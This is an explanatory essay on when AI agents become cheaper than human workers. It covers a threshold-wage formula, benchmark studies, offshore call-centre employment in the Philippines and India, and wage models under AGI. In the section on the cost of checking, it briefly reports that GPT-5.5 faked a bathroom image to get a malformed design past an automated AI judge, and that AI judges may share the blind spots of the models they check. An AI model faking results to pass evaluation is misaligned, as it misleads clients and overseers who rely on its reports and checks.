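McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, so his forecast can be checked sooner than Amodei's. He allows that Amodei could eventually be proved right if AI becomes capable of automating innovation itself.

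## When an AI agent is cheaper than a worker

Amodei expected companies to replace staff soon after AI could match them, but a company also has to compare their costs. The threshold wage is the hourly wage above which giving a task to an AI agent costs less than giving it to a person. As agents get cheaper, the threshold falls, and even lower-paid workers come to cost more than an agent. This reasoning is broadly right, but it leaves out the agent's mistakes and the time people spend looking for them, which often cost more than the AI.

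### Working out the threshold

Suppose a person needs H hours for a task and costs w an hour, so the task costs wH without AI. An agent costs c per attempt. Somebody then spends v hours reviewing the result, which is good enough with probability p. If it isn't, a person does the whole task again. On average, using the agent costs

c + wv + (1 − p)wH

This is less than wH when c is less than w(pH − v). The agent is therefore cheaper when

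w > c / (pH − v)

The bottom of the fraction is the human time that the agent saves, after subtracting the time for review.

If a report takes two hours to write and half an hour to check, and an agent gets it right two times in three, the agent saves an average of 4/3 − 1/2 hours, or 50 minutes, of a worker's time. If each attempt costs $20, the agent is cheaper only when the worker earns more than $24 an hour. A worker on $15 an hour keeps the work, because they cost $30 and the agent costs $37.50, including review and failures. If the price of an attempt falls to $4, the threshold falls to $4.80 an hour and the agent costs $21.50. The same worker would then have to accept less than $4.80 an hour to win the work back. Almost nobody in a rich country works for that little, though some people in poorer countries that export services do.

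A price cut helps only if the agent saves time. With a success rate of one in four, pH is half an hour, which is as long as the review takes. Even if the agent were free, using it would then save nothing, and an agent with a lower success rate would waste time.

The table shows how the result changes. At $30 an hour, a person working without AI costs $60.

| Agent | Price per attempt | Success rate | Review time | Threshold wage | Total cost at $30 an hour |
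|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $20 | 2/3 | 30 min | $24.00 | $55.00 |
| Cheaper | $4 | 2/3 | 30 min | $4.80 | $39.00 |
| Cheaper still | $0.80 | 2/3 | 30 min | $0.96 | $35.80 |
| More reliable | $4 | 9/10 | 30 min | $3.08 | $25.00 |
| Easier to check | $4 | 2/3 | 15 min | $3.69 | $31.50 |
| Unreliable | $4 | 1/4 | 30 min | none | $64.00 |

Once the threshold is well below the going wage, further price cuts matter little. Cutting the price from $4 to 80 cents saves the company $3.20 a report, while raising the success rate to 90 per cent saves $14.

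People also keep much of the work after the agent becomes cheaper. With the $4 agent, they spend an average of 70 minutes on each report, 30 on review and 40 on redoing failures. Human hours per report fall by 42 per cent, and the cost per report, with labour at $30 an hour, falls by 35 per cent. By Bessen's arithmetic, total hours would hold steady if the elasticity of demand were about 1.25.

### Set-up costs and small firms

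Companies usually have to pay to set up an agent, and they spread that cost over the tasks it does. Suppose setting up the $4 agent costs $10,000. A firm with 500 reports to write pays an extra $20 for each, which raises the threshold from $4.80 to $28.80. A firm with 50,000 reports pays an extra 20 cents for each, which raises it to $5.04. Somebody who writes reports for $20 an hour is therefore cheaper than the agent at the small firm but more expensive at the large one.

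*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, measured how much these costs matter for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It identified 414 tasks in American businesses that a vision system might do, such as inspecting goods for damage. The researchers asked people familiar with each task how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years, and compared this with the cost of the workers, including benefits. With benefits, an hour of work costs an employer about 1.45 times the wage, so the $24 threshold corresponds to a wage of about $16.50.

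"Beyond AI Exposure" puts the cost of setting up a custom computer vision system at $1.77 million for engineering alone, plus $243,000 a year for maintenance. In its bakery example, five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, so the bakers keep the task. Across the economy, only 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks were worth automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6 per cent of all pay in the businesses studied, so the share of total pay worth automating was 0.4 per cent.

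Cheaper systems would raise the 23 per cent, but slowly. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed that data and computing were free and set-up cost only $165,000, the share rose to 49 per cent. The number of customers sharing a system matters more. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, estimates that even a firm with 5,000 employees could automate less than a tenth of its vision work by building its own systems. If suppliers sold each system across a whole industry at competitive prices, up to 88 per cent of the pay would be worth automating, and a small firm's size would no longer protect its workers.

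This has largely happened with language models. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, points out that a general-purpose model is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system, because suppliers sell it by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The 23 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what agents will do to office work. But some fixed costs remain. In an example from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an agent that helps a bank sign up customers costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year for 2,500 customers and $15,000 to $20,000 for 5,000. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the fixed cost is about $7,500 a year and each customer adds $2. A bank with 5,000 new customers a year would therefore pay $3.50 for each, while one with 100 would pay $77.

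A company can also choose how good a system to buy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from MIT FutureTech, estimated that making a vision system nearly perfect can cost many times more than making it good. Firms often do best to buy a good system and keep people for the remaining work. On this basis, work accounting for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating at individual firms, mostly by automating part of a task. Li and colleagues expect people and AI to keep sharing tasks in this way, but their own results give a reason for doubt. When many firms share the development cost, the best choice shifts towards better systems that leave people only a small part of the task.

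### How often AI's work is usable

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), MIT FutureTech's other main study, estimates p for office work. It tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an American government database. Experienced workers rated the results over 60,000 times on a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Together, the models reached at least 7 in 60 per cent of cases. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models improved from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Thompson summarises the best models' success rate as about two-thirds, the figure used in the example above.

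A score of 7 meant only that the work was minimally sufficient. The models' work was at least as good as an average worker's about half the time, and better 27 per cent of the time. A company that requires average quality would have to use a p of about one half, which raises the threshold in the example from $24 to $40 for the $20 agent and from $4.80 to $8 for the $4 agent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 50 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for installation and repair paperwork.

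A task's length alone does little to protect a worker's job. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. If the price of an attempt and the review time also rose tenfold, the $24 threshold would rise only to about $28.

Thompson adds that an agent with a two-thirds success rate may do some tasks well every time and others badly, or it may succeed at any given task only some of the time. If a company knows in advance which reports the agent will get right, it can give the agent only those and skip the review. The threshold is then c/H, which for the $20 agent is $10 instead of $24. Knowing which tasks to trust an agent with could therefore lower the threshold about as much as cutting its price by more than half.

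If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most of these tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper bound, because the growth in computing behind recent progress may slow. They also supplied all the information needed for each task and did not count the cost of deployment. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns that the success rates do not measure the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

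### Agents against paid professionals

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested its models against professionals and calculated the cost with almost the same formula as above. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, set tasks from their own work. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the cost estimates, a professional took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361, while a review took 109 minutes and cost $86.

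GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, beat the professional on 39 per cent of tasks. It cost about 76 cents a task, which made it 474 times cheaper than the professional. It was only 1.18 times cheaper once Patwardhan and colleagues included the cost of reviewing its work and redoing every task it did not win. The older GPT-4o cost about 7 cents a task but won only 12.5 per cent of the time. It saved an average of 50 minutes of work but needed 109 minutes of review, so using it would have cost more than not using it even if the model had been free.

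Although GPT-5's threshold wage on these figures was below $1 an hour, using it cut the cost of the work by only 15 per cent. A company may not reorganise a department for a saving of that size.

The estimate may underestimate GPT-5, because a company doesn't always need work that beats an expert's. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and judged only about 29 per cent of its attempts at them bad or catastrophic. If a company could use all the rest, p would be over 0.8 and the model would save more than half of the professional's time. But Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 per cent of the failures, and GPT-5 did worse when they gave it shorter, vaguer instructions.

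Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis, which cost $633 and took 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

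If the agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, succeeding on 15.8 per cent of them saves a client an average of about $100 per project, before paying for the agent and for checking its work. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit, using it would cost more than hiring freelancers even if checking were free. Most projects cost less than the limit, though, and if the average were $50, the remaining $50 would pay for just over two hours of checking at the freelancers' average rate. Clients could also save more by choosing projects that suit the agent, since early successes were mostly in audio, simple images, reports and data retrieval. The success rate has risen sixfold since the launch, so estimates like these will soon be out of date.

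Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a digital profession from end to end. The tests also compare AI with one person, but most companies consist of teams. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers who score the reverse. Each alone has a competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the stronger one, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would be more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than the team.

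That advantage might not last. In their model, AI replaces people gradually as long as it works inside companies run by people. If AI agents could coordinate with one another well enough, firms made up mostly of AI could outcompete human firms, and the job losses could be sudden. A company that compares costs task by task would get little warning.

### The cost of checking

Human review is often the largest cost of using an agent. McKinsey estimates that for a customer service task in a bank, review frequently accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running cost and tokens for 20 to 25 per cent. Free tokens would reduce this cost by a quarter at most, and the bank could save about as much by cutting review by a third. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) cautions that these shares do not describe spending across a whole bank. McKinsey adds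 that tokens cost much more in computing-heavy tasks such as writing code.

The people who check an agent's work may earn more than the people whose work it does. McKinsey reports that specialists in risk and other fields often do the checking. If the reviewer in the earlier example costs $60 an hour, half an hour of review adds $30 to the $4 price of an attempt. The wage above which the agent is cheaper than the person who would otherwise write the report then rises from $4.80 to $25.50 an hour. Until the company finds a cheaper way to check, cheap agents mainly threaten people who earn more than that.

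AI agents can be cheaper than workers even when human review is expensive. In an illustrative case from McKinsey, opening an account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people to oversee them, yet the cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30. McKinsey based these figures on standard benchmarks, not on one bank's accounts. Still, the case suggests that the 70 to 75 per cent isn't necessarily good news for bank staff, because review can make up most of the cost when everything else has become so cheap.

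Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking AI's work to hold back automation for longer than the cost of the AI itself. More computing power makes the work cheaper, but checking it depends on human time. They warn that an AI used to check another AI's work may share its blind spots. The Center for AI Safety found some evidence for this. Its automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the actual design was malformed.

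A company can also check less of an agent's work. McKinsey expects bank experts to review only 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs when it signs up customers. This makes sense for a reliable agent, but if the agent fails a third of the time, most of its mistakes would reach customers. Catalini and colleagues worry that companies will check too little anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. If the company in the example accepted the $4 agent's reports without review, its threshold would fall to $2 an hour, and workers would lose the task to an agent that does it worse.

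### Falling token prices and rising bills

Some companies found in 2026 that AI was more expensive than expected. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did, according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*. Uber's chief technology officer had used up the company's AI budget for the year by April. McKinsey observes that corporate spending on AI is soaring even as the price per token continues to fall.

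Agents are the main reason. Cohen (2026) calculates in *Our AI agent experience* that an office worker who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day uses about 1.3 million tokens a month, which cost roughly $6. An agent uses many more because it reads files, checks its work and tries again when something fails. The $150 limit for one of Fable 5's freelance projects would pay for about two years of that worker's questions. Some employees of the consultancy Accenture were reportedly spending $500 to $1,000 a month before it limited central funding to $29 a person and charged the rest to projects. Even $1,000 pays for only 20 hours of work at $50 an hour, so an agent that costs that much still pays for itself if it saves its user more than 20 hours a month.

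The price of a token also varies widely. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about 25 times as much as an earlier lightweight model. The best agents do not always get cheaper. Fable 5 costs more per token than the other models tested on freelance projects, and Anthropic changed its pricing in response to a surge in demand.

A company's total AI bill is a poor guide to the threshold wage, which depends on the cost of each task. Royal Bank of Canada's token use has risen more than sixfold since its 2025 financial year. If the price per token halved over the same period, the bill roughly tripled. In that case, using the tokens on six times as many tasks would halve the cost of each task and lower a threshold of $4.80 to $2.40. Doing the same number of tasks with six times as many tokens each would raise the threshold to $14.40. The bank gave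 no figure for its costs, so either could be closer to the truth.

Using more tokens on a task can be worthwhile if it makes the agent more reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they spent longer reasoning. Suppose tripling the price of an attempt from $4 to $12 raises the success rate from two-thirds to 90 per cent. The hourly wage above which the agent is cheaper than a worker rises from $4.80 to about $9.20, but for work that pays $30 an hour the total cost falls from $39 to $33. The $12 attempt has the lower total cost wherever labour costs more than about $17 an hour. Companies therefore have most reason to spend heavily on AI for well-paid work, and high spending can be a sign that agents are becoming more competitive with people.

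### Replacing labour and adding output

An AI bill larger than the payroll shows that people are cheaper only if they could do the same work. Catanzaro's team at Nvidia works on deep learning, where much of the computing presumably trains and tests models, and Nvidia could not hire people to do those calculations instead. Whether an AI expense replaces labour depends on what the company would have done without the AI. If it would have paid somebody to do the work, the AI has replaced labour and the threshold wage applies. If the work would not have been done, the AI has added output and nobody has directly lost work, although the company might otherwise have spent the money on staff.

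Cohen, who runs an AI business and invests in others, gives examples of AI replacing paid work and of AI doing work that nobody would have been paid for. An agency had quoted $60,000 to build a website for one of the companies. Three employees with no experience built it in three days with agents, using a few hundred dollars in tokens. Even if each employee cost $500 a day, the total would be around $5,000, and the agency lost a sale. In another case, an AI system that was only supposed to reformat a presentation also found errors in it, which nobody would have been paid to do. In a third, a business had planned to hire several entry-level marketers at about $60,000 each. It instead hired one person at a much higher salary, who used AI to do the marketing and to write analytics software the company would not otherwise have had. That hire replaced several planned junior jobs and also added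 output. Cohen is an enthusiast who chose to describe successes, so his examples show what can happen but not how often.

Freelance markets give a wider view because clients buy work by the project. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. This is consistent with AI leading clients to order work they would not have ordered before. But a client who once hired five freelancers for small jobs might now hire one for a large AI project, which would also raise the average budget. Total hours and earnings across all projects, including those unrelated to AI, would be better evidence of whether freelancers as a group are gaining work.

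## Call-centre workers in the Philippines and India

An AI agent that saves an hour of work is worth $30 to a company that pays its workers $30 an hour, but only $3 to one that pays $3. Workers in poorer countries should therefore be among the last to cost more than an AI agent. But the Philippines and India export a lot of customer service, much of it phone calls and chats that language models handle fairly well, so they are a good test of how much low wages protect workers.

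These workers are exposed to replacement by AI because their work is exported, so a company abroad decides who does it. A company that has sent its customer enquiries to Manila has already separated them from its other work, written instructions for handling them and agreed how to measure the results, which is most of the preparation it would need to give them to an AI agent. It can also let the contract lapse without dismissing any of its own staff.

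### The size of the two industries

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Contact centres and related services employed 1.68 million of them. According to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, the industry provided only 3.8 per cent of Philippine jobs in 2024, but its revenue equalled 8.2 per cent of GDP and it brought in about 64 per cent of the country's earnings from exported services.

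India has about 1.65 million people working in call centres, payroll and data handling, according to a Reuters investigation that BusinessWorld published in October 2025. The trade body Nasscom estimated in *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that this work brought in $59 billion in the year to March 2026. That is about a fifth of India's technology revenue, and the whole sector makes up 7.5 per cent of GDP, so India depends on back-office work much less than the Philippines does.

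Reliable pay figures are scarce. The outsourcing vendor Stealth Agents puts entry-level pay in the Philippines at 50 to 80 per cent above the minimum wage. In Metro Manila, where the minimum rose to 695 pesos a day (about $12) in July 2025, that would be $18 to $22 a day. In India, the AI supplier LimeChat told Reuters that three customer-care workers cost about 100,000 rupees a month, or roughly $375 each.

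Foreign clients pay far more than these wages. The Philippine industry takes in about $21,000 a year per worker, or nearly $90 per working day, which also has to cover managers, offices, equipment and profit. A client considering AI compares its price with that $90, not with the $20 a day that a new recruit earns, so low wages protect the recruit less than they seem to.

### The price of an answered enquiry

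Suppliers of customer-service AI have charged in several ways. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents per resolved enquiry. Salesforce, a customer-management software company, launched its AI agents in October 2024 at $2 a conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In 2025 LimeChat charged about $1,130 a month for what it described as the work of at least 15 people.

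The table compares these prices with the cost of human labour, assuming each worker handles 20 enquiries a day for 240 days a year. The American figure is based on an employee cost of $30 an hour, including benefits.

| Who answers | Cost per enquiry |
|---|---|
| American employee | $12.00 |
| Philippine contractor, as billed to the client | $4.40 |
| Salesforce agent (2024) | $2.00 |
| Intercom agent (2023) | $0.99 |
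| Indian worker employed directly by an Indian firm | $0.94 |
| LimeChat agent (2025) | $0.19 |

An American company that uses a Philippine contractor could save money with either American agent. Salesforce's agent would need to resolve only about 45 per cent of conversations to pay for itself. If the contractor's staff handled 40 enquiries a day, the cost per enquiry would fall to $2.20 and the agent would have to resolve about 90 per cent. An Indian firm that employs its own staff would have no reason to buy either American agent at these prices, but LimeChat's agent costs a fifth as much as the firm's workers. Suppliers can charge less where labour is cheap, so low wages will stop protecting workers once someone sells an agent at a local price.

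These comparisons overstate the advantage of AI agents. They leave out set-up and checking, and Intercom can count an enquiry as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, even if the customer has given up. Suppliers' promises also vary widely. LimeChat advertises an 80 per cent cut in the number of workers needed, while its rival Haptik advertises a 30 per cent cut in support costs.

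### Where agents cost more than offshore staff

The consultancy Bain & Company observes that AI agents already cost more than offshore workers in some fields, though it calls these fields "sparse". The price of a token fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025, but token use grew 4.5 times, so total spending more than doubled. Companies also tend to move to the newest model instead of keeping an older one as it gets cheaper. Bain found that the cost of each task often stayed flat as a result.

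Bain's observation probably still holds for complicated work, but it looks out of date for routine customer service. A survey by Nasscom and Krisp, a company that sells voice AI, found that 61 per cent of organisations in India had cut the cost of each eligible interaction by more than 20 per cent (Free Press Journal, *Voice AI Gains Momentum In India*, October 2026). That figure excludes calls that a company considers unsuitable for AI, and only 13 per cent of organisations were expanding voice AI across several kinds of customer contact.

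Better engineering can also make AI agents cheaper, even if token prices do not fall. Bain & Company cites the American telephone company AT&T, which reported a 90 per cent cut in costs after it had large models pass tasks to smaller, specialised ones. An outsourcing contract that is cheaper than an agent one year could therefore be much more expensive the next.

### Employment and hiring through 2026

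Philippine contact centres have kept growing. They employed 1.62 million people in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and their trade association expects about 1.73 million in 2026 (Quiambao, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026). The association expects revenue to grow faster than employment, rising by 5 per cent in 2026 (Manila Bulletin, *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs*, 2026).

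India's slowdown is much sharper. BusinessWorld reports that its back-office firms added 177,000 workers in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23, but fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years. AI probably does not explain the whole fall, because hiring collapsed in 2023–24, when chatbots were much less capable and companies everywhere were recovering from a pandemic hiring boom.

Indian technology employment as a whole is still rising. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* reports Nasscom's estimate of 135,000 net new jobs in the year to March 2026. Yet India's top IT firms added a combined total of only 17 people in the first nine months of that year, according to Hiru News. Much of the sector's growth is in offices that multinationals run for themselves in India, so work that contractors lose can stay in the country. Hiring has since weakened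 again. HAN Digital's *India’s IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026) forecast fewer than 70,000 net new jobs between April and September 2026, compared with about 95,000 a year earlier.

The worldwide figures are worse. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office employment, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has grown. This comparison is better evidence of AI's effect than the worldwide total, because a general slowdown would have hurt both kinds of work.

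Growth in the Philippines is compatible with a worldwide decline if the remaining work is moving to cheaper countries. South Africa fits this explanation. According to *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026), its outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018. But if the worldwide market keeps shrinking, a country can't keep growing indefinitely by taking a larger share of it.

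Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is more optimistic. According to Fortune, he argues that large-scale displacement of office workers should show up first in the Philippines and India, but unemployment has fallen in both countries since 2021. National unemployment is too broad a measure to test this. If a tenth of Philippine outsourcing jobs disappeared and none of the workers found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Slok also notes that employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. This is stronger evidence, but Punongbayan points out that hiring might have been even higher without automation.

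Workers who leave call centres rarely move up. In middle-income countries, Revelio found that only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Klarna and other announced cuts

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Klarna used outsourcing companies for this work, so it was mainly their staff who lost work. Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, reports that Klarna admitted that relying only on chatbots had lowered its service quality.

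Klarna kept using AI, however, and late in 2025 it said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the rehiring. The reversal shows that customers wanted the option of talking to a person, but it isn't evidence that the 700 jobs came back.

Indian employers have had similar trouble. Misra reports that Ramani Dathi, chief financial officer of the staffing firm TeamLease, told Reuters in May 2026 that firms that had halved their staff after adopting AI were returning within months because they still needed people to manage the tools. Dathi had an interest in saying this, since TeamLease supplies contract workers and was advising clients to keep 20 to 30 per cent of their workforce on outsourced or variable terms. The advice would also hurt workers if permanent jobs came back as temporary ones.

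Claims from AI suppliers need the same caution. LimeChat's co-founder said in 2025 that its engineers had helped automate 5,000 Indian jobs. At the company's quoted price, its 2024 sales of $1.5 million would cover enough AI to do the work of about 1,700 people. The claim could be true if sales roughly tripled the next year, which is possible for a fast-growing company. Even so, 5,000 jobs are only 0.3 per cent of India's back-office workforce.

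Some companies have replaced workers with AI, but in small numbers. The Media Ant, an advertising agency in Bengaluru, replaced a six-person call centre with a voice agent called Neha. It also replaced 15 salespeople with bots that find and email possible customers. Cuts of this size would not show up in industry job counts until thousands of firms had made them.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2031

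The Philippine industry association, IBPAP (2026), expects the industry to have 1.85 million to 2.14 million workers and revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion by 2028. Its original targets, set in 2022, were 2.5 million workers and $59 billion. Zapanta, in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, attributes the expected slowdown in revenue partly to AI. Punongbayan thinks the lower employment target partly corrects ambitious expectations and does not by itself show that AI is reducing employment. Reaching the original target would have required employment to grow by 9.6 per cent a year from 2025. Reaching the top of the new range requires about 4 per cent a year, close to the 3.7 per cent growth in 2025.

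In the lower scenario, employment slips from 1.89 million to 1.85 million while revenue rises, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Revenue per worker grows by 10 or 11 per cent in both scenarios, but total revenue grows by 7 per cent in the lower scenario and 25 per cent in the higher one. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much more foreign clients will buy, which is the question Bessen raised about demand for cotton cloth.

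NITI Aayog's range for India is wider. It expects customer service employment, which was between 2 and 2.5 million in 2023, to be either 1.8 million or 3.1 million by 2031. These figures cover a more broadly defined sector than the count of 1.65 million. The higher forecast is based on India acting on NITI Aayog's proposals, such as a national AI training programme, so it is as much an argument for them as a forecast. The investment bank Jefferies was gloomier in September 2025, predicting that AI would cost Indian call centres half their revenue within five years.

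Politics could produce the same losses without AI. Punongbayan notes that American proposals to discourage companies from using foreign call centres might lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. If employment there falls in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much automation contributed. In India, however, Nasscom said in November 2026 that AI was already narrowing the country's labour-cost advantage and that some clients were taking work back in-house, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

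### Growing rich through cheap labour

The consequences could reach well beyond call centres. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI could undo much of what poorer countries gained from world trade over the previous half-century. These countries had abundant labour and grew by exporting goods and services that needed a lot of it. If machines can do the work, that labour is worth less, and the price of these countries' exports falls relative to what they import. The profits go mainly to the few countries where the leading technology companies are based.

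A poor country can hardly tax people and companies abroad that gain from AI. If AI took over half of the Philippine industry's $40 billion of work at a quarter of the price, AI suppliers would receive $5 billion and foreign clients would save $15 billion. The Philippines would lose $20 billion in revenue, equivalent to about 4 per cent of its GDP, and its government could tax little of that money. The country would keep some of it if Filipino contractors ran the AI agents themselves, which is roughly what the industry hopes to do.

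The main reply is that poor countries are short of expertise, and AI could make it cheap. A village without a doctor has more to gain from a competent AI medical assistant than a city full of specialists. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of likely mistakes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without, although patients did not report significantly better recoveries. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial found that secondary-school pupils learned a good deal from six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching. India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's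 arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025.

Both sides could be right, because the gains and losses would reach different people. Better forecasts may raise a farmer's harvest, but they do not replace a former call-centre worker's wages or the foreign currency that the Philippines earns from outsourcing. Countries with little outsourcing have less to lose now, though they may never get the chance to build an industry like the Philippines'.

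International organisations mostly expect the gap between countries to widen, and the United Nations Development Programme titled its 2025 report on the subject *The Next Great Divergence*. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that generative AI could affect 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries but only 11 per cent in low-income ones. With fewer exposed jobs, low-income countries face less displacement but also have less work that AI can make more productive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated the same year that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would be unlikely to close the gap completely.

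An average of 11 per cent can also hide who holds the exposed jobs. Revelio cites an ILO working paper which found that the exposed jobs in lower-income countries are disproportionately entry-level office jobs, which have given women and young people a way into secure work.

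## Wages if AI can do all work

A worker displaced by today's AI can, in principle, move to tasks that machines do badly. Nobody could do that if AI, using robots for physical work, could do every task. Economists call such a technology artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, while Barnett expects wages to fall eventually below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. Both accept that a worker could not earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, but they disagree about whether a person could live on that amount.

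### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo, a Yale economist who helped to develop the task model and has advised Anthropic since May 2025, starts from two premises. AI can replicate any kind of work if it has enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. People, machines or a mixture of both can then do each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour devoted to it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. For some work α may be enormous, but it is always finite.

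A type of work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without its price rising excessively. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples, though the boundary would depend on what people in the future want.

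Machines eventually take over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained the electricity grid and machines did everything else. The number of people is roughly fixed, so the grid would stop expanding while the number of machines that needed electricity kept rising. An extra hour of maintenance would become more valuable than anything else the compute could do, so the owners of the compute would switch some of it to maintenance. The same would happen with every other bottleneck. People could still maintain the grid alongside the machines, and they might keep some supplementary work to themselves because compute had more valuable uses.

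The price of compute therefore limits wages. If the compute that can do an hour of an electrician's work rents for $40, no employer has a reason to pay the electrician more than $40 for that hour. But the wage does not fall to zero, because hiring the electrician frees compute that somebody else would rent for $40. The hourly wage is P × α, where P is the price of a unit of compute and α is the number of units needed to do an hour of the person's work. This is the threshold wage for an agent that never fails and needs no review, applied to the whole economy. People who can do several kinds of work earn the most in the kind that takes the most compute to replicate. Pay for purely human supplementary work stays below the limit, since machines would take over the work if pay rose above it.

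In the basic model, P settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing even though output keeps growing as fast as compute. Restrepo also considers a case where machines do scientific research. The resulting improvements in technology make each unit of compute more productive, and by the same formula wages would keep rising, but still more slowly than output.

### Why the labour share tends to zero

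Since people and machines are interchangeable in this economy, workers' share of income cannot exceed their share of the total capacity for work:

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute means the compute needed to replace everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. The table uses the lower figure, which gives a total of 10²⁶ operations a second for ten billion people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at 10²² operations a second. The table starts from that figure and assumes that AI compute doubles every two years.

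| Machine compute (operations a second) | Year reached | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2025 | 99.99% |
| 10²⁵ | 2045 | 91% |
| 10²⁶ | 2052 | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 2058 | 9% |
| 10²⁸ | 2065 | 1% |

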